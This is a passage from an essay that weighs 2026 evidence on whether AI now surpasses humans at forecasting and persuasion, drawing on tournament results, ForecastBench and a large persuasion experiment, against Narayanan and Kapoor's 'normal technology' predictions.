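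*AI forecasting in 2026* also casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had caught up, because they relied on questions whose answers were already known. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system that scored about the same as superforecasters on such questions. Its developers tried to hide later news from it, but 1.65 per cent of the search results still contained some.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, in a field of hundreds. A year earlier, a program based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551.

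Winning the Cup takes persistence as well as judgement. All 36 entrants who finished above the Gemini program had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and answering that many is easier for a program than for a person with a job. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

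The best evidence for a ceiling comes from comparing forecasters with crowds. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so they could copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the results of the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August. Among those with enough finished questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to matching the price. Since two such different kinds of forecaster both fell just short of it, the price may be close to the best forecast anyone can make from public information.

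Some bettors seem to beat the markets. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But a few people will get rich by luck in any large market, so one fortune is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, as worded, still holds in late 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on ordinary questions, but the evidence that they equal them is much stronger than the evidence that they beat them. It also reports experts' view that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. *AI is Not Normal Technology* called the prediction already "being falsified", partly because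 language models had overtaken the public, but the prediction was about trained forecasters.

Equal scores don't prove a ceiling, either. A system that keeps improving has to pass through the human level, so both sides should expect a tie at some point. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a much stronger case if the scores then stayed at the human level for several years while AI improved at other things.

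The way AI caught up also casts doubt on their view that speed seldom matters. According to Telling the Future, research that would take its author a week can take an AI half an hour. Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often guess at such details because looking them up would take too long.

### Debate champions and canvassers

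AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

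The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

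The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

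The AI's advantage came mostly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

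In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

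These results don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because nobody in the experiments clearly acted against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier study, in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, which kept the debaters from pasting in prepared answers, one of the simplest tools a trained persuader might use.

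A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers would have to try to talk people into decisions that hurt them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases are a serious reason for concern, but they can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

The experiments do undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected little improvement because they thought people were already near the limit in persuasion. The AI changed opinions over 50 per cent more than elite debaters did, so people were not near the limit, at least in text conversations. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

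Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about both predictions and most of their wider thesis could still hold, because it is largely about how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggests that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not quite understand that view. The thesis was never only a prediction that AI models would stop improving. But slow adoption doesn't limit how capable a mind can be, and so doesn't support the argument that humans are near the limit.

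### What a small lead could mean

A slightly more accurate forecaster can gain a large advantage. Suppose a market sells a 60p ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 0.7. Her expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. But if she stakes a quarter of her current money on each of 100 such bets in turn and wins 70 of them, she will finish with nearly nine times her starting money, provided her bets don't move the price.

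Large effects are still not evidence of a mind far above ours. A person who could read the languages could do in a week the research that the AI forecaster does in half an hour, and an AI that wrote at a debater's pace was only as persuasive as the debaters. On this evidence, AI's lead in forecasting and persuasion is mostly what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that their claim is true almost by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. For example, a chess beginner who plays whatever Stockfish recommends will match Stockfish while contributing nothing. It is much more informative to compare AI with people who have only simple tools, as the forecasting prediction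 does.

Small leads over humans in forecasting and persuasion don't count against the premise that minds far above the human are possible. A person is no better than a mouse at predicting a fair coin toss, so a task with little room for improvement can't measure how far apart two minds are. The argument that humans are already near the limit would threaten the premise only if nearly every important task were like this, but predicting the shapes of proteins and proving long-open conjectures had more room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many there are.

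The number also depends on how finely people divide up the tasks. There may be little room to improve on the best forecasts of who will win an election, but far more room to improve at predicting which policy would prevent a war or a recession. The policy questions are conditional, and researchers are still working out how to test forecasters on them.
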